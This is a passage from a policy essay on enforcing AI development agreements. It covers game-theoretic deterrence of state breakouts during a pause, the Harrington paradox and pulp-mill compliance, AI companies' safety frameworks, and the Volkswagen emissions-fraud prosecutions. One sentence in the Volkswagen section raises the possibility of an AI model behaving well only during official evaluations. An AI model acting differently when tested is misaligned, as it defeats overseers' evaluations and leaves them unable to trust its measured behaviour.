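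The two countries in the example would not accept that much monitoring. Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so they would accept at most 0.056 discoveries a month. Even at that rate, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

### The shrinking response window

The follower in Gan's model starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

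Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after one year of compliance, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

The deterrence threshold stays at 32 percent throughout the pause, but reaching it gets harder. Monitoring that starts with a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time has only a 17 percent chance by month 24, and the two countries would have to more than double their monitoring to make up the difference. After month 18.9 of Plan A's intended 60-month pause, the monitoring needed would cost the two countries more than cooperation is worth to them.

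That date depends heavily on the assumptions. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart its program after discovering a violation or computing power doubled every three months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. The countries could also extend it by committing to the same safety research and verifying it, which would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

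The model also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage once it overtakes the leader's frozen AI models, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months overtakes the leader. But the leader then resumes development on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's earlier lead would not be decisive.

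The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, as opposed to catching up. With a response window of ten years, one discovery every 26 years on average would reach the 32 percent threshold. How much monitoring a pause needs therefore depends largely on what a cheating state must achieve before the others can no longer respond.

### Why near-equal rivals are harder to deter

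A follower that relies on its own research catches up faster than one that depends on the leader's ideas, because its progress doesn't slow as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries in Gan's example would accept.

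If the two countries had equally capable models, any secret progress would put the violator ahead at once. An agreement could then work only if a small lead was not worth much. Gan finds that the two countries could never sustain a pause if six months of progress were enough for a decisive lead, but could sustain one for about a year if a decisive lead took 12 months of progress.

The deterrence threshold also depends on each side's prospects in a race. Suppose the leader expected to win 60 percent of the control in a contested race and the follower 40 percent, and the pause preserved those shares. Cooperation would be worth less to the follower, but a successful breakout would be worth as much as before. The follower's threshold would therefore rise from 32 to 43 percent, and the agreement would last less than three months. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China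 to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### When a breakout is worth much more

A breakout payoff of 3.2 is only 28 percent more than the cooperation payoff of 2.5. A government that expected breakout to bring a decisive advantage might value it far more. The table shows how the threshold changes with the breakout payoff if the cooperation payoff stays at 2.5.

| Value of a breakout | Value if caught and punished | Chance of a response | Deterrence threshold |
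|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.0 | 100% | 32% |
| 3.2 | 1.0 | 50% | 64% |
| 3.2 | 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 50% | none (167%) |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 75% |

With a breakout worth 10, the threshold is 7.5/9, or about 83 percent. Reaching it within a 12-month window would take almost five times as much monitoring as in the original example. That would cost each country about 4.0, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation.

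This calculation assumes that a breakout gives a state something it could not get through cooperation or a race. If control over the future is instead worth more in general, then half of it is worth more too, and the threshold rises less. Raising the value of control in Gan's formula until a breakout is worth 10 gives a threshold of 57 percent.

Doubts about whether a rival would respond raise the detection threshold as much as a bigger prize does. If a government thinks its rival would respond to a discovered violation only half the time, the threshold doubles to 64 percent. It might think so because the evidence would be ambiguous, or because it expects the rival to be too afraid of a race to restart one. If the breakout is worth 10 and the government has the same doubts, even perfect monitoring would not deter it.

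### Does fear of catastrophe deter states?

A government may hold back because it fears losing control of its own AI. This fear is central to an earlier analysis by Aarne and Petrie (2025) in *Part III* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees. These guarantees are security processors attached to AI chips that can prove how the chips have been used or block forbidden uses.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning, is greater than 1. They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The cheater would therefore need a chance of winning above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. They think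 fast detection would keep its chance well below that, closer to 50 percent.

The 74 percent is a chance of winning, so it is not comparable with Gan's 32 percent. If we assume that a cheater wins 95 percent of the time when nobody notices and 50 percent of the time when the rival responds, it translates into a detection threshold of 47 percent. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold would be 88 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is very sensitive to the value of winning. They also note that governments would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more tempting than their model suggests.

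Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. If both states consider that harm great enough, both prefer to pause. If they consider it intermediate, each prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. But when the two states are nearly tied, the fear of being overtaken tends to dominate and both race. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls to show that fear of losing control is growing, but these are weak evidence of what a government would decide in secret.

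*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which states are already racing. An AI catastrophe would harm every country, whichever of them caused it. If its rival is going to race anyway, a government faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so that risk does not affect its decision. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before a race has started and restraint can be stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first.

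The disagreement is largely about how much danger a government thinks its own violation would add. Under Gan's payoffs, if a government believed that its secret program would be as dangerous as an open race, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, a breakout would be worth 2.2. That is less than cooperation, so the government would comply without any monitoring. If it instead put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent whatever anyone did, a breakout would still be worth 2.2, but cooperation would be worth only 1.6, and the detection threshold would rise from 32 to 50 percent.

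Fear of catastrophe also weakens the penalty. Gan based the simulations on a scenario in which a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race, and a follower that knew the leader would wait would have nothing to fear from detection. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

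### Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes

A government unwilling to restart a dangerous race could threaten other consequences. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, proposes increasingly serious ones, such as tougher inspections and suspending access to each other's markets. Salib wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into an agreement, and the same threat could help keep China in one.

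Others propose attacking the AI program itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, recommends that an American project include, from the start, operations to disrupt adversaries' similar projects. In Plan A, the world deliberately enters what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft would also allow cyberattacks and military strikes.

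A harsher response helps less than a more certain one. In Gan's example, a response that left the violator with nothing would lower the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 32 to 22 percent. But if fear of retaliation made that response only 50 percent likely to be carried out, the threshold would be 44 percent, higher than the 32 percent needed when a restarted race is certain to follow detection.

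Sabotage deters violations only if a country can avoid it by complying. The operations described in *America's Superintelligence Project* would target rival projects whether or not they had broken an agreement. If a country expected such attacks to reduce the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.0, it would have less to lose by cheating, and the probability of detection needed to deter it would rise to 55 percent.

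### The security cost of being inspected

Several kinds of monitoring could together produce a 32 percent chance of detection even if each was weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the six worked independently, each would need only a 6 percent chance of exposing a violation in time. For a combined chance of 83 percent, each would need about 26 percent.

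However, a determined state could weaken several of them at once, for example by intimidating staff who might blow the whistle or give interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical methods until researchers solve a number of open problems. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

States may refuse effective monitoring even when it is available. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is rare. As Daley explains their argument, a state must reveal enough to show it is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other outside surveillance are not enough and inspectors must enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

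Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and look distinctive. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

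Better technology may not solve this. AI can help inspectors find violations, but it can also help them infer secrets from data that seemed harmless when a country handed it over. A country that fears this will share less, its rival will become more suspicious and ask for more, and the agreement may fail even though the monitoring has improved. Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can verify what the inspectors collected and kept, but doubts this would prevent all leaks.

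Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not these security harms. At the start of the pause, each country is 0.64 better off than it would be in a race, after subtracting the resources spent on monitoring. After a year, this advantage falls to 0.30. If a government thought that inspections would expose secrets worth more than this advantage, it would reject the agreement, even if the inspections would have deterred its rival.

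### How a state's calculation differs from a company's

| | Frontier developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Mostly profit | Military and political power, and security against a rival |
| Penalty | Fines, prison, dissolution | A renewed race, sanctions, sabotage or war |
| Who punishes | Its own government | Rival governments |
| Time available to respond | Possibly years | Until the state gains a decisive advantage |

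The $500 billion developer in the earlier example would lose 100 times its $5 billion gain if its government dissolved it, so a 1 percent chance of detection was enough to deter it. The state in Gan's example would lose only about twice what it could gain. A larger penalty is hard to find because governments have few ways to hurt a major power without hurting themselves. A renewed race harms the responding country as much as the violator, while a regulator loses very little by fining a company.

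Detection must also come sooner to deter a state than to deter a company. A court can convict a company five years after a secret training run and still seize its assets and imprison its managers, unless the run has put the company beyond the government's reach. In Gan's example, a discovery in month 13 would come too late to deter the follower.

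## Pulp mills and AI companies: why firms obey when penalties are small

The thresholds calculated so far assume that a company obeys a law only when breaking it would cost more. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington wrote that American regulators seldom inspected the factories covered by pollution law and seldom fined the violators they found, yet the factories seemed to comply much of the time. This appeared to contradict the assumption, and economists now call it the Harrington paradox. If companies often obey for reasons other than legal penalties, an AI agreement could restrain them with less monitoring than the formulas imply.

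### Harrington's explanation

Harrington showed that a regulator can get more compliance from small fines by treating firms according to their record. Firms in good standing face few inspections and low fines. A firm caught violating moves to a strict group with more inspections and higher fines, and it can leave only by passing an inspection. Firms in the strict group therefore comply partly to get out of it.

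Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, turned the model into a laboratory game. A firm in good standing has a 20 percent chance of being inspected each period and pays 50 if it fails. In the strict group, the chance is 50 percent and the fine is 300. If complying costs 200 per period, a firm in the strict group that considered only the current period would violate, because the expected fine is only 150. But complying also gives the firm a chance of returning to good standing, where the expected fine for violating is only 10.

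Assume that passing an inspection restores good standing 90 percent of the time, so a complying firm has a 45 percent chance of leaving the strict group each period. The game has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each period, so future costs count for a little less. Let A be the total expected cost for a firm now in good standing, and B the total for a firm now in the strict group. If the firm violates in good standing and complies in the strict group, then

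A = 10 + 0.9(0.8A + 0.2B)

B = 200 + 0.9(0.45A + 0.55B).

Solving these gives A ≈ 599 and B ≈ 877. A firm that went on violating in the strict group would never leave it, and would pay an expected 150 per period for a total of 1,500. Complying is much cheaper in the long run, although it costs more than the expected fine in any single period. The same calculation for other values shows where the incentive fails:

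| Cost of complying per period | Chance that passing an inspection restores good standing | Total cost of complying in the strict group | Total cost of always violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 468 | 1,500 |
| 200 | 90% | 877 | 1,500 |
| 200 | 10% | 1,737 | 1,500 |
| 375 | 90% | 1,592 | 1,500 |

In the last two rows the firm never complies. With a 90 percent chance of restoration, it will comply only if compliance costs no more than about 350. The firm in the second row complies only while in the strict group, about 31 percent of the time, and pays an average of about 7 per period in fines. Harrington's model explains how a regulator can get some compliance cheaply, but not why some firms obey all the time.

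People's compliance differed less between the two groups than the theory predicts. When 114 undergraduates played the game, those facing the conditions in the second row complied 11 percent of the time in good standing and 63 percent of the time in the strict group. The theory predicts that they would never comply in good standing and always comply in the strict group.

Other economists have questioned whether this explains why regulators seem lenient, or whether it is the best policy. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) suggests that an agency may overlook a firm's violations in one place in return for better compliance in another. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that under the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom offended. Threatening such firms takes few resources because the regulator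 rarely has to carry out the threat. A regulator of frontier developers would therefore be unwise to treat a developer leniently because of its clean record.

### Why pulp mills did more than the law required

Pulp mills are useful for studying motives other than fear of penalties, because they pollute heavily and regulators watch them closely. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) studied 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington State and Georgia, using interviews and pollution data from 1998 and 1999. Nine mills in the United States and Canada released on average only 38 percent of the organic pollution their permits allowed. American mills faced a more punitive system, with more frequent penalties and costly private lawsuits, but they were no cleaner overall than mills elsewhere.

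Regulation still mattered a great deal. The largest cuts in pollution came from expensive equipment that mills installed because of new or expected rules, knowing that their competitors would have to buy it too. But differences in regulation could not explain why some mills were so much cleaner than others.

Reputation was part of the reason pulp mills obeyed the law when penalties were small. Two of the mills in Washington State operated under the same laws, one on the waterfront of a fairly large city and the other in a small company town. Commuters drove past the city mill, and environmental groups visited it several times a month. It released about a quarter as much organic pollution as the small-town mill, even after the researchers adjusted for that mill's dirtier technology.

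A good reputation also brought lighter regulation. When the state required both mills to plan for controlling dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching, it gave the city mill 18 months to submit one report, while the small-town mill had to submit three documents within ten months. This treatment resembles Harrington's two groups, except that a mill's standing depended on trust as well as inspection results.

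Customers and investors gave companies reasons both for and against cutting pollution. A mill in Georgia cut its chlorine pollution after European customers worried about dioxin in nappies. A mill in British Columbia stopped using chlorine altogether, but its paper was cream-coloured and cost more to make, and mounting losses forced it to use some again. Investors distrusted companies with dramatic accidents or penalties, but they also wanted returns.

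Managers' attitudes were the strongest predictor of pollution. Kagan and colleagues sorted mills into types ranging from "environmental laggards" to "true believers" before analysing the pollution data, and found a correlation of 0.76 between management type and organic pollution. With so few mills, they could not separate the effect of managers' beliefs from that of money, and mills whose owners had been more profitable earlier in the decade also tended to be cleaner. The sample probably also makes the industry look better than it is, since the worst offenders have reason to turn researchers away. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) reached a less hopeful conclusion about trucking firms in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*.

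### Reminders and reassurance

In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005), the same three researchers examined whether punishing one firm changes what others do. They chose eight serious American pollution cases and surveyed 233 firms in the same industries and regions by telephone. Only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 percent remembered a fine against some other company. Sixty-three percent said they had at some point acted after hearing of a penalty elsewhere. Most of those firms had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all firms surveyed had installed new equipment.

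Fear of the law does not seem to explain these responses. Firms that thought detection and a fine were more likely were no more likely to have acted. Of the firms that guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most of the firms already intended to comply. News of a penalty reminded their compliance staff to check for mistakes and reassured managers that competitors who cheated would not get away with it.

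Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the 5 percent got caught.

Studies of what firms did suggest that penalties have a stronger effect than studies of what firms remembered do. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine for water pollution reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other plants took the regulator more seriously. Shimshack and Ward (2007) found that even plants already below their legal limits cut their discharges after regulators fined another plant. Managers may attribute some behaviour to good citizenship when it depends on enforcement.

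### Was compliance as high as it looked?

Harrington's puzzle disappears if the factories were not complying. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, points out that agencies usually list a factory as compliant unless they have shown that it is not. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Another early study found that 65 percent of industrial sources violated the limits, but that sources were in violation only 11 percent of the time. An industry's compliance rate therefore depends on whether it is measured by the share of sources that violate or by the time spent in violation.

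In *A dissolving paradox* (2004), Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian records and found little that was puzzling about firms' compliance. Inspectors visited the firms about once every 27 months on average and seldom sought criminal penalties. However, the violations that went unpunished were minor and common. Serious violations carried a credible threat of harsh punishment and were rarer, much as Becker's theory predicts. In the 2006 version, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle called the pattern only "less paradoxical".

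A later Norwegian experiment confirmed that self-reported compliance is unreliable. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) and the environmental regulator randomly assigned firms to different kinds of audit. On-site inspections found more violations than self-audits did. Telling firms to expect more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but firms complied substantially better after an audit. The experiment was small, and the regulator relied heavily on warnings, which may explain why the announcement had no effect.

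The same doubt applies to the pulp-mill study, because mills monitor and report their own discharges. The study is still good evidence that companies respond to neighbours and customers, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors are unnecessary.

### How AI companies have kept their commitments

AI companies have made many safety promises that no law required. Twenty companies signed commitments, first announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks for assessing and controlling severe risks from their models. Twelve had published one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the nonprofit SaferAI reviewed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

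Some companies kept their promises late. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025, then missed its own May deadline for the final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitments, which Google denied.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54 percent, so stronger promises were possible. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without clearly explaining why.

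These scores rate what companies promised, not what they did. Rating what they did is hard because most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who would decide. A pulp mill's permit sets a numerical limit, and anyone with the data can compare the mill's discharges with it. An agreement that capped training computation would be more like the permit than like these frameworks, because it would also set a numerical limit.

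Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with modest fines for breaking them. The requirement may encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model.

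There seems to be no published compliance rate for the law's first year. The apparent absence of fines is weak evidence of good behaviour, for the reason Heyes gave about factories listed as compliant. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing such laws, that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. They think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, outsiders can't say with much confidence how well the companies are complying.

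### When one violation could win the race

A mill that exceeded its permit might save some money on treatment, while a frontier developer that secretly trained a forbidden model might hope to overtake all its rivals. Most of the motives for obeying found at the pulp mills would weaken as that potential gain grew.

Reputation, customers, investors and the fear of stricter rules restrain a company only if it thinks someone might find out. A pulp mill's neighbours can smell it, but a data centre running a forbidden training job looks much like one running a permitted job. These pressures increase the loss from being caught, but detection is still necessary. Suppose exposure would cost the $500 billion developer from the earlier example $20 billion in lost customers, staff and investment. If the developer would also forfeit its $5 billion gain, the deterrence threshold is 20 percent, far below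 the 99.98 percent under a $1 million fine alone. Adding the earlier example's 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion lead raises the expected gain to about $55 billion and the threshold to 73 percent. If the developer could keep that larger gain after being caught, even certain exposure would not deter it.

Good standing also loses its value if the developer expects the race to end soon. In the laboratory game, a firm with a compliance cost of 200 complies while in the strict group because it expects many more periods. If the chance of the game continuing fell from 90 percent to below about 49 percent, violating would cost the firm less than complying. Similarly, a developer that expected to gain a decisive advantage within a year would have little reason to care how often it was inspected afterwards.

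Managers' beliefs can restrain a company even when nobody is watching, but in AI they may also encourage violations. A mill manager could not think that polluting a river would protect it, but an AI executive might sincerely believe that the world would be safer if their company reached superintelligence before a careless rival, and break the agreement out of duty.

Competition has already weakened some voluntary promises. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. OpenAI has said since April 2025 that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that it made little sense to stop while competitors continued. The pulp mill that gave up chlorine before its competitors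 did also retreated for a similar reason.

An AI agreement would remove part of this excuse by binding rivals too. If most developers resemble Bowles's 75 percent, they would accept a limit as long as they believed others were keeping to it. Inspections would then be useful even at companies that did not intend to cheat, because the results would reassure everyone else.

Moderate monitoring would probably be enough for routine duties such as registering chips and reporting training runs, since a company gains little by breaking them and its compliance staff would mostly be correcting mistakes. But a secret training run above the limit would be deliberate, and a government would be taking a large risk if it relied on the developer's reputation or conscience to prevent one.

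## Volkswagen's emissions fraud: prosecuting executives and engineers

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software cut the car's output of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, during a test and let it rise far above the legal limit on the road. The scandal cost the company tens of billions of euros, but most of that loss fell on shareholders, few of whom had any part in the fraud. Prosecutors have spent a decade trying to punish the people who did. Their record gives some idea of what an AI executive or engineer might expect after a secret training run.

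### How outside researchers exposed the fraud

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them around the American west coast. In May 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it.

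Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software, but California's air regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then told the company they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, 16 months after the report and seven years after the first of the cars went on sale.

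The researchers needed no warrant or informant because anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it. Outsiders could test a released AI model in much the same way, and might discover that it behaved well only during official evaluations. They could not test a model that a developer kept on its own servers. A seven-year delay would also be far too long if a secret training run could produce a decisive advantage.

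### What the company paid and who was convicted

Volkswagen has paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Euronews (2025). More than $20 billion went to the United States, where the company pleaded guilty in 2017. Outcomes for individuals varied much more.

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager of an environmental office in Michigan | 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine (US, 2017) |
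| James Liang | Engineer who helped develop the software | 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine (US, 2017) |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development, 2007–2011 | 4 years 6 months in prison (Germany, 2025, not final) |
| Hanno Jelden | Senior engineer | 2 years 7 months in prison (Germany, 2025, not final) |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the VW brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended (Germany, 2025, not final) |
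| A department head | Diesel emissions control | 1 year 10 months, suspended (Germany, 2025, not final) |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million payment (Germany, 2023) |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen | No verdict |

The four German sentences from 2025 followed a trial of nearly four years at the court in Braunschweig, the nearest to Volkswagen's headquarters. Claims Journal (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. Stadler's sentence was part of a plea deal, and DW reported that he admitted letting cars with the software stay on sale after the scandal became public. As of May 2025, he was the highest-ranking former executive convicted, according to Fortune (2025).

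Winterkorn, who resigned in 2015, denies criminal responsibility. His trial began in September 2024 and stopped within days, after he had an accident. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that the court has since provisionally discontinued the trial because he is unfit to stand trial.

Cases against another 31 defendants were still open in Braunschweig when the court convicted the four managers, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal*. Eight of them have since avoided trial by making payments, including a former head of Volkswagen's American business who reportedly paid €48,500. The fifth and probably last large trial opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* says the court has scheduled hearings until December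 2028, more than 13 years after the fraud came to light. Four trials are now running in parallel, and their defendants are presumed innocent.

### Why the United States punished Volkswagen first

European law had banned such software since 2007, but Germany's vehicle regulator, the Federal Motor Transport Authority, did not find it. European regulators approved cars based on laboratory tests, which the software could recognise, and seldom checked cars already on the road. After the scandal broke, the authority ordered a recall but did not fine the company. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany in 2016 for failing to apply its penalties.

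Germany also had reasons to go easy on Volkswagen. The company is one of its largest employers, and the state of Lower Saxony, which employs the Braunschweig prosecutors, holds 20 percent of the voting rights. The prosecutors still fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, but only €5 million of that, the legal maximum, was punishment. The other €995 million took away the company's economic benefit. If prosecutors measured that benefit correctly, the deterrence threshold (the chance of being fined above which the fraud loses money on average) was 995/1,000, or 99.5 percent, under the German fine alone.

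American prosecutors could act without Germany's permission because Volkswagen had sold the cars in the United States and lied to American regulators to get them approved. The company also had a subsidiary, dealers and future sales there that it needed to keep.

American prosecutors had much less power over people. Germany's constitution forbids the government to extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union. The prosecutors charged Winterkorn in 2018, but he could avoid an American trial by staying in Germany. But the FBI arrested Schmidt, also a German citizen, at Miami airport in January 2017 as he was going home from a holiday.

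Neusser was charged in the same American indictment as Schmidt and had held a much more senior job. He stayed in Germany and eventually received a suspended sentence, while Schmidt got seven years. The courts dealt with different offences, so the sentences are not strictly comparable, but where each man was arrested or tried probably mattered more than his rank. The same problem would arise under an AI agreement, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Neither could count on putting the other's AI executives on trial unless they travelled.

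### The company's penalty and the manager's

Suppose the software saved Volkswagen €500 on each of the nine million cars at issue in the fifth trial, or €4.5 billion in total. Even if the company kept all the savings, the deterrence threshold would have been 14 percent, meaning that a 14 percent chance of losing €33 billion was enough to make cheating a bad bet.

Nobody at Volkswagen could have known in advance how large the penalties would be. The company pointed out in 2016 that the largest comparable American fine before the scandal was $100 million, which Hyundai and Kia had paid for overstating fuel economy. A company that expected to lose $100 million and gain €4.5 billion would cheat even if certain to be caught. A huge penalty deters only those who expect it, which is a reason to write the penalties for breaking an AI agreement into law beforehand.

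Suppose a Volkswagen manager would earn an extra €1 million in bonuses and promotions by solving the emissions problem on schedule, and owns €500,000 of company shares. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in the first days of the scandal. A fall of that size would cost the manager about €167,000, so if the manager could keep the extra pay, the company's punishment would not be a deterrent even if detection were certain.

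Prison changes this only if it is likely. Suppose the manager would give up €5 million to avoid it. If prison always followed detection, a 19 percent chance of detection would be enough to offset the bonus. If prison followed half the time, the chance would have to be 38 percent. If it followed one time in ten, the threshold would be 150 percent, so even certain detection would again not outweigh the bonus. So far, the Braunschweig court has sentenced two of about 35 defendants to unsuspended prison terms.

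Delay weakens the threat further. Hadler left his post in 2011 and was sentenced in 2025. For someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a penalty 14 years away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

An engineer may gain even less from a fraud, but may risk a career by telling a superior that the car cannot meet the emissions limit. If refusing means losing a job now and taking part brings a small chance of prosecution much later, a fine on the company will hardly affect the engineer's decision.

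### Who pays the executives' damages?

Companies can also sue their own executives, but Volkswagen recovered little from its top executives. In 2021 it agreed to settle its claims against Winterkorn for €11.2 million and against Stadler for €4.1 million. ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026) says that Winterkorn reportedly earned about €120 million during his tenure, so his settlement would be about 9 percent of his earnings. Abendzeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) puts the damage attributed to Stadler at about €300 million, more than 70 times what he agreed to pay.

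The insurers who cover claims against Volkswagen's directors and officers agreed to pay most of the rest, about €270 million. In return, Volkswagen gave up claims against up to 170 other current and former board members (Fassbach 2025). It also promised to protect Winterkorn and Stadler against certain claims by third parties. Investor groups objected that the two men would pay part of their share by waiving salary they may not have been entitled to.

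German courts have since undone much of this arrangement. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice annulled the shareholders' approval of the insurance settlement because the meeting's agenda had not mentioned the 170 people. Shareholders approved a revised version in June 2026, which an investor association is also contesting. In October 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Celle declared the approval of Stadler's settlement invalid (ntv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026). These rulings may eventually make the executives pay more, but they were based on what shareholders were told, and none sets a minimum that an executive must pay.

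A law enforcing an AI agreement could forbid companies to insure or reimburse their managers for penalties. Otherwise the company may end up paying a fine meant for the manager.

### Legal routes to the people in charge

Fraud normally requires intent, so prosecutors must show what each person knew. This is easiest with the engineers who wrote the software and hardest with executives who received only summaries. Volkswagen's own inquiry concluded that Winterkorn and Stadler had been negligent in failing to promptly investigate signs of illegal software. Negligence can support a claim for damages but does not prove fraud, so executives can lower their risk of a fraud conviction by not asking questions.

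For some offences, American law gets around this with the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, though nobody showed that he knew of the shipments. In United States v. Park (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. Park had delegated the cleaning, but the government only had to show that he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. He could have escaped conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

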